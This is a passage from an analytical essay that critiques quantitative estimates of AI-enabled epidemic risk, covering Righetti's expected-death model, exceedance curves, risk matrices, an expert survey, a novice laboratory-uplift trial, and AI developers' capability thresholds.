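| STEM graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| Laboratory success also rises in the other two groups | 0.69% |
| Intent also doubles among people without doctorates | 1.14% |

The trial result accounts for about a third of the increase. Nearly half comes from the doubling of intent, which no laboratory trial would measure, since the participants are paid volunteers. That doubling adds 0.45 percentage points in the AI scenario, compared with 0.04 at the baseline, because it applies to many more capable people.

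Righetti's own simulations show the same interaction. If only the laboratory success rate of STEM graduates rises, to 10%, deaths stay below 10,000 a year. If only their intent rises, to one attempt per million people, deaths stay below 33,000. If both rise, deaths exceed 100,000. He warns that estimates that ignore such interactions may be far too low. That seems right, but it also means the headline figure depends on a guess about how potential attackers would respond to news of AI's abilities. One reviewer considered raising the rates of intent but decided it would be too speculative, and two others made similar points.

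The study of attack plans has no visible effect on the calculation. The share of people who overcome practical obstacles is the same in both scenarios, because Righetti assumes that AI's help with planning would be cancelled out by the fact that the people it newly enabled would be less capable on average than those who could already succeed. A reader therefore cannot tell how much lower the estimate would be if an AI system passed the laboratory threshold but failed the planning one.

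He also adds the trial's 10 percentage points to the success rate of the whole group. But participants have a financial incentive to keep going for three months, and on his figures only about a third of real attackers who put in a month would last that long. If only that third benefited, and by at most 10 points, the success rate of STEM graduates would rise to about 4% instead of 11%, and the yearly chance of an epidemic would be about 0.7%. These estimates may be too low, since people who persisted for longer could gain more than the trial showed, and AI might encourage people to persist.

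The trial result would also be imprecise. With 50 people in each group and success rates of 1% and 11%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be roughly 1 to 19 percentage points. Righetti asks readers to assume that another team could replicate the finding, which would reduce this imprecision.

### Why the "expected deaths" are medians

An expected value is a mean. A few very large results can raise it far above the median, which is the middle value of the simulated results. If nine results in ten are 1,000 deaths and one is 100,000, the median is 1,000 and the mean is 10,900.

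Righetti describes the figures of 2,000 and 14,000 as expected deaths, but they are medians. In the caption to his summary figure, he gives his estimates as 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, and in his discussion of the simulations he calls the baseline of about 2,000 the median. The figure of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, however, is close to a mean. If deaths per epidemic follow a lognormal distribution (bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale) with a 90% range of 100,000 to 10 million, the median is 1 million and the mean is about 2.7 million. A worked example in his appendix gives the same mean for that range.

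This explains why multiplying the published figures does not give the published number of expected deaths. A 0.15% chance of 2.5 million deaths is 3,750 expected deaths, but the published figure is 2,000. Using the median of 1 million deaths gives 1,500, which is closer.

Righetti does not publish means in his headline results, but a reader can estimate them from his intervals. For a lognormal quantity,

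mean = median × exp(σ² ÷ 2), where σ = ln(upper end ÷ lower end) ÷ 3.29

and the ends are those of the 90% interval. For the baseline, 35,000 ÷ 146 gives a σ of about 1.67, so the mean is about four times the median, or 8,000. For the AI scenario the same calculation gives about 58,000. In the table below, only the top row contains Righetti's own figures. The others are arithmetic from his published intervals and central values.

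| Method | Baseline | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the simulation | 2,000 | 14,000 | 12,000 |
| Central probability × 2.5 million | 3,750 | 26,250 | 22,500 |
| Mean, from the intervals for deaths | 8,000 | 58,000 | 50,000 |
| Mean probability × 2.5 million | 8,600 | 65,000 | 57,000 |

The last two rows use different intervals but give similar results, which is some reassurance that the lognormal assumption is not badly wrong. At $8.75 million per death, an increase of 50,000 deaths comes to about $440 billion, more than four times the headline figure.

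The yearly probabilities are also central values of wide ranges. Someone betting on whether an epidemic will happen next year, who thinks the chance could be anywhere from 0.02% to 1.4%, should use the average of the possible chances. Under the lognormal assumption, that average is about 0.34% at the baseline and 2.6% with AI, more than double the published figures.

Medians, unlike means, do not add up across threats, so they cannot serve as the common unit. Adding Righetti's 2,000 to a true expected value for road deaths, for example, would combine two different kinds of number. There is still a case for publishing medians, because a few extreme draws can move a mean a long way, and analysts know least about the shape of the extreme tail. A median is more stable and perhaps closer to what people mean by a best guess.

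The simulation also combines two kinds of spread. The probability of an epidemic is uncertain because analysts lack evidence. Deaths per epidemic vary largely because epidemics differ in size, and would still vary if analysts knew the whole distribution. A calculation of expected deaths should average over deaths per epidemic, then report a range that reflects the uncertain probability. For the baseline, this means multiplying the whole range of probabilities by 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, which gives 500 to 35,000 expected deaths with a central value of 3,750. The published lower end of 146 is lower partly because some of the simulation's draws have small epidemics.

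### How the uncertainty accumulates

Uncertainty grows as the model multiplies its inputs together. In Righetti's baseline, the upper end of the range is 18 times the lower end for the number of capable people, 70 times for the chance of an epidemic and 240 times for deaths.

Even these ranges may be too narrow. The yearly chance of an attack runs from 0.02% to 6% for people with doctorates alone, a factor of 300, but from 0.1% to 8% for all three groups together, a factor of only 80. A total is less uncertain than its parts when the errors in the parts are unrelated, because an overestimate for one group often offsets an underestimate for another. Here the errors are probably related, since an analyst who has misjudged how rare it is to want to cause an epidemic has probably misjudged it for all three groups. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the range for the total would be about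 0.02% to 9%.

In the scenario with deadlier epidemics, the range for deaths per epidemic, 100,000 to 100 million, spans a factor of 1,000, but the range for deaths per year spans a factor of only about 250. Multiplying by an uncertain, independent probability should widen the range, so either the simulation cut off part of the tail or it used a narrower input than the table shows. This makes the 52,000 figure less reliable than the other results and a doubtful basis for estimating a mean.

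The structure of the model could also bias the result downward. Righetti warned his reviewers about what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. An estimator who breaks an event into many steps may give each step a modest probability and forget that anyone who has completed the early steps is probably unusually able and determined, which makes the product too low. Suppose that 10% of people could complete each of two steps. Only 1% would complete both if success at one were unrelated to success at the other, but 10% would if the same people succeeded at both. To account for this, Righetti adjusted the inputs by hand and asked reviewers for an overall estimate that could differ from the model's. One reviewer replied that laboratory and practical success were too intertwined to separate.

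### The review panel

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the estimates in March and April 2025. Righetti recruited the experts by convenience but chose them to include differing views, and the Forecasting Research Institute recommended the superforecasters. He advised the reviewers to spend about five hours on the task and paid the experts $1,000 and the superforecasters $400. The reviewers gave a range for each parameter, saw the result the model calculated from their answers, and then gave an overall estimate. Afterwards they read a summary of one another's reasoning and could revise their estimates.

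| Overall estimate | Righetti | All reviewers (median) | Experts only (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, baseline | 0.15% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, with AI | 1.05% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Deaths per year, baseline | 2,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Deaths per year, with AI | 14,000 | 8,000 | 7,000 |

The expert reviewers' median estimates imply 6,000 more deaths a year, half of Righetti's figure. Much of the gap arises early in the model, because the median expert thought AI would raise the number of capable people to 350,000, while Righetti estimated 981,000. For the deadlier scenario, the experts' median was 68,000 deaths, higher than Righetti's 52,000.

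The two sets of figures are similar given the uncertainty, as Righetti says. But the agreement is weak evidence that he is right, because the reviewers had read a draft containing his estimates and reasons before giving their own. He acknowledges this as a trade-off for giving them more information. The reviewers also disagreed with each other a good deal, which the medians hide. For some parameters, one reviewer's 90% range did not overlap with another's. The median reviewer's range spanned about one order of magnitude for the number of capable people, two for the chance of an epidemic and three for deaths.

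The experts' median estimate of the chance of an epidemic tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%, but their median estimate of deaths rose by only 40%, from 5,000 to 7,000. These medians can't be reliably combined, because each is the middle answer to a separate question, and the expert in the middle on probability may not be in the middle on deaths. Dividing deaths by probability would imply that AI makes each epidemic less than half as deadly, which nothing in the scenario suggests. Three hypothetical experts could produce exactly these medians even if none of them thought that AI changes the size of an epidemic.

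| Expert | Yearly chance, without and with AI | Deaths per epidemic | Deaths per year, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10%, 0.14% | 5 million | 5,000, 7,000 |
| B | 0.2%, 0.6% | 500,000 | 1,000, 3,000 |
| C | 0.5%, 1.5% | 1.2 million | 6,000, 18,000 |
| Median | 0.2%, 0.6% | 1.2 million | 5,000, 7,000 |

The median probability comes from expert B and the median deaths from expert A. Two of the three experts think AI triples the death toll, yet the median rises by 40%. The mean rises from 4,000 to about 9,300. The real experts' overall estimates could also depart from the model, which is a second reason their answers might not multiply. An analyst who wants to know how much AI changes expected deaths should calculate the change for each expert and then combine the results.

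### Two published versions

GovAI's web page for the report gives different results. It summarises Righetti's conclusion as a rise in the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.1% to 0.6%, equivalent to about 10,000 expected deaths a year or $120 billion. The page doesn't make clear whether the 10,000 is the total or the increase. The dollar figure works out to $12 million per death, whereas the full report uses $8.75 million.

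The web page has no date or version note, and it is unclear from either document which one replaces the other. The full report cites work from October 2025, so its text was finished at least six months after the review panel. The web figures may come from an earlier draft, but this is a guess. The web page's two probabilities also happen to match the median for all eleven reviewers. The full report is better to cite because readers can trace its figures to published inputs.

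The headline death toll differs even within the full report. The abstract gives 12,000 additional deaths, valued at about $100 billion. The conclusion gives the same dollar figure for 14,000 deaths, which is the total with AI and includes the 2,000 expected without AI.

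## The case for stating the chance of exceeding a given death toll

Any estimate of expected deaths, including one built from Righetti's inputs, depends heavily on the worst epidemics, about which analysts know little. Analysts can avoid this problem by instead stating the chance of an event above a certain size. "A 0.3% yearly chance of an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people" gives both the rarity and the scale of a threat, which a figure for expected deaths does not.

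A single exceedance probability doesn't show how far deaths might rise above the chosen death toll. A whole exceedance curve would show this, but an analyst drawing one must estimate the chances of events that nobody has ever seen.

### How to read an exceedance curve

The horizontal axis of an exceedance curve shows the number of deaths, and the vertical axis shows the chance of at least that many. Analysts usually mark both axes in powers of ten, because on ordinary axes the rare, large events would lie too close to zero to see. An invented curve might pass through these points:

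| Deaths in the year | Yearly chance of at least this many | Deaths × chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 2 |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 50 |
| 1 million | 0.05% | 500 |
| 100 million | 0.001% | 1,000 |

The chance that the toll falls between two sizes is the difference between the curve's heights at those sizes, so the chance of at least 10,000 deaths but fewer than a million is 0.45%. The curve never rises as the toll grows, because every year with at least a million deaths also has at least 10,000. Where the curve is level, no year's toll falls in that range.

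Each product in the last column is a lower bound on expected deaths. If the annual chance of at least 100 million deaths is 0.001%, expected deaths are at least 1,000 a year, whatever the rest of the curve looks like. The products grow from row to row because the chance falls more slowly than the toll rises. On such a curve, the largest events contribute most of the expected deaths.

Safety engineers use a similar measure called the frequency–number (F–N) curve. Charles Sturt University's *Societal fatality risk levels*, a teaching page, describes the curve's vertical axis as the number of events per year with consequences greater than a given size. For rare events, frequency and probability are almost the same, so one accident per 1,000 years is about a 0.1% chance each year. But an F–N curve counts the deaths in each event separately, while the table above uses the total for the year. If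 ten attacks a year each killed ten people, the yearly toll would be 100, so a toll of at least 50 would be certain, but the F–N curve would show zero events with more than ten deaths.

### Why regulators demand lower frequencies for larger accidents

Regulators set limits on risk by drawing lines on the F–N diagram. According to TÜV Rheinland's *Societal risk criteria*, they commonly draw two. Risks above the upper line are intolerable, and risks below the lower line are broadly acceptable. The operator must assess risks between the lines further and reduce them as far as is reasonably practicable.

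Burnup and Smith report that British industry widely takes its risk boundaries from *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), a guide by the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator. The guide gives a single reference point for accidents with many victims, treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 years. Officials later applied this test to about 1,400 sites that handle dangerous substances, and about 50 failed.

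To judge accidents of other sizes, an analyst has to extend the point into a line, and its slope is a policy choice. With a proportionate slope, an accident with ten times the deaths must be ten times rarer. Dutch guidelines for chemical sites have used a steeper slope, which means such an accident must be a hundred times rarer. In the table, both lines start from the British point.

| Deaths in one accident | Highest tolerable frequency, proportionate slope | Highest tolerable frequency, steeper slope |
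|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 years | 1 in 5,000 years |
| 500 or more | 1 in 50,000 years | 1 in 500,000 years |
| 5,000 or more | 1 in 500,000 years | 1 in 50 million years |
| 100,000 or more | 1 in 10 million years | 1 in 20 billion years |

TÜV Rheinland notes that a steep slope builds in an aversion to multiple deaths and favours designs with less potential for a large accident, and that regulators' criteria vary widely.

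One reason for this aversion is public reaction. Charles Sturt University suggests that people accept that individuals come to harm every day, but that many victims at once are more newsworthy and cause more concern. *Valuation of health and safety benefits*, a UK government study, starts from the finding that people fear some causes of premature death considerably more than others. Another reason, which does not depend on fear, is that a large enough disaster can overwhelm hospitals and disrupt government and trade, and a death count leaves out this damage.

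The main objection is that a steep slope can lead to more deaths. Suppose a regulator can spend the same money to prevent either ten expected deaths from small accidents or two from a large one. If the large accident is above the line and the small ones are below it, the rule requires spending the money on the large accident, which results in eight more expected deaths. This objection is strong if public alarm is the only reason for the slope. It seems weaker for an epidemic that could disable the institutions needed to respond to it, since each additional death might then do more harm than the last.

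These limits would also be hard to apply to AI in practice. Engineers can estimate a frequency of one in a million years from records of how often valves and pumps fail. Nobody has comparable records for deliberate epidemics, so nobody could show that an AI developer had met a limit of one in 10 million years. Another difficulty is that the limits apply to individual sites, while estimates of epidemic risk usually cover the whole world.

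### The Forecasting Research Institute's survey

The best-known estimate of this kind for AI comes from a survey the Forecasting Research Institute published in July 2025, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute describes it as the largest study to date of expert views on the subject. TIME reports that the institute questioned 46 experts and 22 superforecasters between December 2024 and February 2025.

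The experts included heads of leading molecular biology laboratories, members of an engineering biology consortium, researchers at biosecurity think tanks and people who had attended major workshops on AI and biosecurity. Of the 46 experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had doctorates. People who attend workshops on AI and biosecurity may be more worried than other biologists, so the panel's median may differ from the profession's. The institute invited the superforecasters because they had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

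Respondents estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then gave new estimates for thirteen scenarios, each assuming that AI systems had reached a stated level of performance by early 2026. In separate questions, they assumed that AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to complete difficult laboratory work, and estimated how much safeguards would reduce the risk.

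| Condition | Median expert's chance for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to complete difficult laboratory work | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on DNA suppliers | 0.4% |

The safeguards were a ban on releasing the weights of the most advanced models, protection against attempts to bypass a model's restrictions, and a legal requirement that companies synthesising genetic material screen customers and orders. The institute says the superforecasters' results were similar to the experts'.

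If the chance stayed at 0.3% a year, it would add up to about 3% over a decade, or about 14% if it stayed at 1.5% a year.

TIME presents the 0.4% as a fall from 1.5%, but the starting point was 1.25%, in a different scenario. It also calls the medians averages. Its headline, that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely, depends on a later finding. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran the troubleshooting test and found in April 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model already matched a group of top-performing virologists. Most respondents had not expected this until after 2030.

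The experts would not necessarily put the risk at 1.5% now. A forecaster who expects a result after 2030, and has to imagine it in early 2026, will probably conclude that AI is advancing faster in other ways too, so part of the rise may reflect those advances and not the skill that the test measures. Experts who learn that AI has passed may also decide that the test was easier than they had thought.

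The institute's chart shows a 95% confidence interval around each median, which indicates how much the median might change with another sample of experts. It does not show how much the experts disagree, and their estimates can differ widely. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a later survey by the institute in which the median for a similar event was again 0.3%, but a quarter of respondents gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more.

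Better survey design could help somewhat. Anterola and colleagues recommend using a structured method to draw out disagreements and training participants in calibration, which means matching their stated confidence to how often they are right. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes calibration against real outcomes as an unresolved problem, and adds that even the baseline is uncertain because groups of experts disagree with one another.

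### Converting the survey result into expected deaths

Every epidemic in the survey kills more than 100,000 people, so a 0.3% yearly chance implies at least 300 expected deaths a year (0.003 × 100,000), and a 1.5% chance implies at least 1,500. If AI only adds epidemics and leaves the others as they were, the increase is at least 1,200 expected deaths a year.

To go beyond these minimums, an analyst must assume something about size. A common assumption for epidemics is a power law, in which the chance falls by a constant factor each time the toll increases tenfold:

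P(D ≥ x) = p × (x₀ ÷ x)^α

Here p is 0.3%, x₀ is 100,000 deaths, and α determines how quickly larger epidemics become rarer. The table shows three curves that all pass through the survey's median. It caps the toll at one billion deaths, because the average would otherwise be infinite when α is 1 or less.

| α | Yearly chance of at least 10 million deaths | Average deaths per epidemic | Expected deaths per year |
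|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00003% | 200,000 | 600 |
| 1 | 0.003% | 1 million | 3,100 |
| 0.5 | 0.03% | 20 million | 60,000 |

Three experts could therefore give the institute the same answer even though their views implied expected deaths that differed by a factor of 100. Raising the cap to eight billion, roughly everyone alive, would increase the bottom figure to about 170,000 a year and leave the top one almost unchanged.

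Data on past epidemics narrow the range somewhat. Most of the size distributions that Righetti compared imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. With a 0.3% annual chance, that would be 3,000 to 13,500 expected deaths a year. Much of that average comes from a small chance of epidemics that kill more than 100 million people. Without them, the averages fall to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million deaths, or 1,200 to 3,300 expected deaths a year. These figures are probably all too low for the survey's question, because Righetti counts any epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths, and the average for epidemics with more than 100,000 must be higher.

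A deliberate epidemic might also differ in size from a natural one. When Righetti asked respondents in the institute's survey about size, they, and especially the experts among them, considered human-caused epidemics with more than 100 million deaths far less likely than the historical data imply. He suggests that a pathogen able to kill that many people may be much harder to create on purpose. If the respondents are right, the higher estimates of expected deaths are too high.

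### Severity lines in law and company policy

Lawmakers and companies have also chosen death tolls above which an event counts as catastrophic or severe, and they have chosen very different ones.

| Source of the line | People | Money | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage | A single incident |
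| OpenAI's framework of April 2025 | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Not specified |
| UK National Risk Register, top band (2023) | More than 1,000 killed | Tens of billions of pounds | A reasonable worst case |
| Righetti | More than 10,000 killed | None | One epidemic, over three years |
| Forecasting Research Institute | More than 100,000 killed | None | One epidemic |

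New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, used a different threshold from California's, of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The amendments that completed the law in 2026 largely adopted California's definitions.

The 2001 anthrax letters caused too few casualties to meet California's threshold. The smallest epidemic that would qualify for the institute's survey is about 2,000 times that threshold. A developer could therefore face a substantial chance of an incident that is catastrophic under California law, but only a tiny chance of an epidemic as large as the survey describes.

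The legal and company thresholds also do not specify a probability. SB 53 refers to a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to such an incident, but does not define how likely the incident must be. HSE uses almost the same death toll, but with a frequency of once in 5,000 years. Without a stated frequency, two developers can agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether its risk is material.

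### Limits on one incident and limits on a year

A limit on the size of a single incident does not limit the total harm in a year. Thirty incidents that each killed 40 people would cause 1,200 deaths, and none would reach California's threshold. A limit on yearly expected deaths has the opposite problem, because a limit of 300 would allow a 0.3% chance each year of an epidemic that killed 100,000 people.

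Righetti runs into this difficulty when he compares his result with OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which he puts at $100 billion. He concludes that the AI capability he studied would meet the definition, because 12,000 additional deaths a year are worth about $100 billion. But that figure is a yearly average, while OpenAI's definition describes an outcome. At his value of $8.75 million per death, an epidemic that killed about 11,400 people would cause $100 billion of harm. Nearly every epidemic in his model would therefore count as severe even without AI. In his main scenario, the capability raises the chance of such an outcome from about 0.15% to 1% a year, but OpenAI's definition doesn't include a probability to compare with that increase.

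A yearly limit also has to be divided among everyone who contributes to the risk. Industrial criteria usually set a maximum for all the hazards at a site, and engineers must divide it among the possible accidents. If a government tolerated an additional 0.1% yearly chance of a major epidemic from AI, ten developers could not each add the full 0.1%, because together they would add about 1%. Each would need a smaller share, and it would be hard to check whether developers had stayed within their shares if several companies' models had helped the same attacker.

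### Risk matrices

Many organisations use a risk matrix instead of curves or exact figures. A risk matrix is a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of impact along the other. The 2023 edition of the National Risk Register, the UK government's public assessment of the most serious risks facing the country, uses a five-by-five grid. Its likelihood bands are below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. Its bands for deaths are 1–8, 9–40, 41–200, 201–1,000 and more than 1,000.

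The standard critique, Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), showed that a matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different size, and can even rate the smaller of two risks higher. With the register's bands, a 0.9% chance of 50 million deaths sits one likelihood band below a 1.1% chance of 1,001 deaths. Both are in the top impact band, so the second risk is placed higher, even though its expected toll is 11 deaths, compared with 450,000 for the first.

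Cox found that the errors are worst when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more severe events are rarer. Decisions based on a matrix can then be worse than random. Biological threats probably fit this description, since small attacks have been more common than large ones.

Righetti suggests that the AI capability he studied would move the threat into a more concerning category in frameworks like the register. On his figures, the chance of an epidemic over two years, the period the register uses for malicious threats, would rise from 0.3% to 2.1%, moving the threat up one likelihood band. In his deadlier scenario, the average epidemic kills four times as many people, but the threat stays in the same cell because its impact was already in the top band and its likelihood rises only to 2.6%.

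Defenders of matrices can reply that the register is mainly meant to help people prepare. A hospital planner needs to know which emergencies are plausible and roughly how bad they could be, and a grid is enough for that. Its bands also avoid a false impression of precision. Extending the scale to 10,000, 100,000 and a million deaths would separate many of the threats it now combines. Cox advised using matrices with caution and carefully explaining the judgements built into them, but did not call for a complete ban. These replies justify using a matrix to list emergencies to plan for, but not to decide how much to spend on each.

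### What a cut-off leaves out

A single exceedance probability has a similar weakness at its upper end. Under the institute's question, 100,001 deaths and 50 million deaths count the same, and an epidemic that kills 99,999 people does not count. This could distort the choice of safeguards. Suppose every epidemic above the threshold would kill at least a million people, and a better public health response would halve each toll. Expected deaths from these epidemics would fall by half, but the chance of more than 100,000 deaths would not change.

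The choice of death toll can also change which group of forecasters appears more worried. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that in a 2022 tournament run by the institute, biological risk experts predicted more uses of biological weapons that would kill at least 1,000 people than superforecasters did, but fewer that would kill at least 100,000.

The obvious remedy is to ask about several thresholds, such as 10,000, 100,000, one million and ten million deaths. The answers would give points on the curve, and an analyst could check whether a group's estimates for different death tolls were consistent. This makes surveys longer and requires people to distinguish between very small probabilities, such as one in 10,000 and one in a million, with little experience to guide them.

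Supporters of a single death-toll threshold can also argue that people can later check the forecast, though a year without such an epidemic would barely favour a forecast of 0.3% over one of 1.5%. The death toll itself may also be disputed. Righetti notes that one dataset records 2.5 million deaths from COVID-19 in its first 72 weeks, while the estimate of excess deaths over three years is about 20 million.

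A stronger argument for a cut-off is that forecasters can estimate the chance of exceeding it without estimating the size of the worst possible epidemic. In the power-law example, expected deaths ranged from 600 to 60,000 a year, although the chance of exceeding 100,000 deaths stayed the same. An analyst who publishes that chance can make the assumption about size in a separate step, where others can see it and replace it with their own.

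## The case for reporting AI capability and uplift instead of casualties

A forecaster who gives the chance of a large epidemic still has to guess how many people will attempt an attack and how often they will succeed. The main alternative is to report only an AI system's capabilities and how much it improves people's performance, both of which researchers can test. The large AI developers mostly take this approach in their safety policies.

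*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a policy paper from the University of California, Berkeley, explains that capability measures avoid the uncertainty that accumulates when analysts estimate likelihoods. It cites a study estimating that a laboratory accident could cause a global pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years. Critics heavily disputed the estimate because of the many assumptions behind it. A dispute about a test result is easier to settle because another team can rerun the test. Even so, the paper calls capability an imperfect proxy for risk.

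### Four ways to report a result

The easiest measure to obtain is a benchmark score. Researchers give an AI system a fixed set of questions and compare its score with that of human experts. The comparison measures the system's knowledge, but not whether a person could use that knowledge.

To measure uplift, researchers need two groups of people, one with AI and one without. They can then report the difference between the groups' success rates, the ratio of the two rates, or whether the difference crosses a threshold. The table applies these units to one task from a 2025 laboratory trial, in which 68.8% of novices with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without.

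| Unit | Result |
|---|---|
| Difference in success rates | 13.5 percentage points |
| Ratio of success rates | 1.25 |
| Ratio of odds | 1.8 |
| Threshold of 25 points crossed | No |

The odds are the number of successes for each failure, about 2.2 with AI and 1.2 without. The ratio of odds is always further from 1 than the ratio of success rates, so a reader who mistakes the first for the second will overstate the effect.

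The maximum possible ratio of success rates also depends on the task. If 55.3% of people succeed without AI, no system could double that rate, but if 1% succeed, a system could in principle multiply it by 100. Ratios therefore tend to look largest on very hard tasks, where studies also have the fewest successes and the least precise estimates of the ratio.

A threshold gives the simplest answer, but it discards the size of the effect, so a system that barely crosses it gets the same result as one that far exceeds it.

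### A trial with 153 novices

The task in the table comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which describes its randomised trial as the largest and longest of its kind in a physical laboratory. For eight weeks from June 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks in up to 39 four-hour sessions. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to have the internet and the leading AI systems from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked.

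Staff supplied a fully equipped laboratory and safety training but no instructions for the tasks. The people judging the results did not know which group each sample came from. Hong and colleagues had registered their main outcome, completion of a core sequence of three tasks, in advance.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial found no benefit from AI on its main outcome, but with only nine successes in total, it could easily have missed a benefit.

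Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without, and outside forecasters had also expected rates well above those observed. With so few people succeeding, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

They then fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The earlier interval has the same upper end but comes from a different calculation.) They had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less weight than a registered result.

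The interval is consistent with AI lowering novices' success rate or more than doubling it. Suppose 20% of novices can complete a task without AI. A ratio of 0.74 would reduce that to about 15%, a ratio of 1.42 would raise it to 28%, and a ratio of 2.62 would raise it to 52%. Under the model, there is an 85.5% probability that AI helps at least a little. The trial proves neither that AI gives novices no help nor that it produces a 40% improvement. It is evidence against very large effects, such as a tenfold improvement on the average task, for the people and AI systems in the trial.

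For the core sequence alone, the model estimates a ratio of 1.32, even though slightly fewer people completed it with AI than without. The model also uses results from the other tasks and differences between participants, and the AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The 1.32 estimate is more trustworthy if success at one task helps predict success at another.

The result also depends on which outcome researchers report. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Researchers who reported only completed sequences would conclude that AI made no difference, while those who reported steps would conclude that it helped fairly consistently. Because both reports would be accurate, researchers could choose whichever suited them unless they had registered the main outcome in advance.

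### Expert-level scores and novice performance

The AI systems in the trial included OpenAI's o3, which had matched leading virologists on the troubleshooting test described earlier. Novices who could use it were still no more likely to complete the core sequence. An expert-level benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a novice with the same system will perform like an expert.

Hong and colleagues suggest two explanations: novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, and some of the skills may be easier to learn by watching than by reading. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI system. Participants may also have used the systems poorly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis. But participants who used AI more did not do better on the only task with enough successes to check this.

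*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on work done entirely at a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The two trials differ in other ways too, but the gap fits the view that AI helps most where the obstacle is a lack of information. A developer who tests only written answers would miss the obstacles that remain in the laboratory.

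### Why the result does not describe later models

The trial tested the AI systems of mid-2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 became available to participants on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues note that newer specialised systems make fewer of the errors that held participants back, and that people are becoming more skilled at using AI. They warn against using the result to estimate the worst the most advanced systems could do.

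The design also limits how far the result applies to real attackers. The trial was easier than a real attempt because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. But they had only eight weeks and could not work in teams, ask other people for help or study outside the sessions, which made it harder.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. A year earlier, a participant at the Federation of American Scientists meeting said that research shaping policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and tested models created in 2022. A laboratory trial takes months to plan, run and analyse, so its results will usually describe models that developers have already replaced. This weakens the claim that researchers can simply measure uplift. An estimate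 of laboratory uplift for the newest model is a forecast, although it rests on better evidence than an estimate of how many people want to cause an epidemic.

### What the developers' thresholds describe

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. An AI system reaches the first if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background produce and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches the second if it can replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon whose consequences could equal or exceed those of COVID-19.

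Both thresholds describe capability. The reference to COVID-19 sets a scale of harm, but the policy attaches no probability to it, so readers can't use it to calculate expected deaths. Anthropic revised the second threshold in May 2026 to better fit the threat it has in mind.

The policy's safeguard recommendations still refer to risk. For the first threshold, Anthropic recommends that a developer show that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". This is a claim about marginal risk, which capability tests alone cannot support. Anthropic also says its new Risk Reports quantify risk across all its deployed models.

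OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) treats biological and chemical capabilities as a single category. It classes a capability as High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and as Critical if it could create unprecedented new ones. In this category, High means the model could enable novices to create biological or chemical threats. These levels also describe capability, although they refer to the company's definition of severe harm. OpenAI was still using them to classify new models in 2026.

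Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. According to Raman and colleagues, the biological levels in the 2024 version described how far a model could help non-experts, with a separate level for help to experts. The company's more recent cyber threshold refers to additional expected harm at severe scale, as Anterola and colleagues noted. Taken literally, that wording requires estimating how many attacks would occur and how much damage they would do, as well as testing the model. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on that update, welcomes the new levels but objects that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgement.

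### Why uplift is not risk

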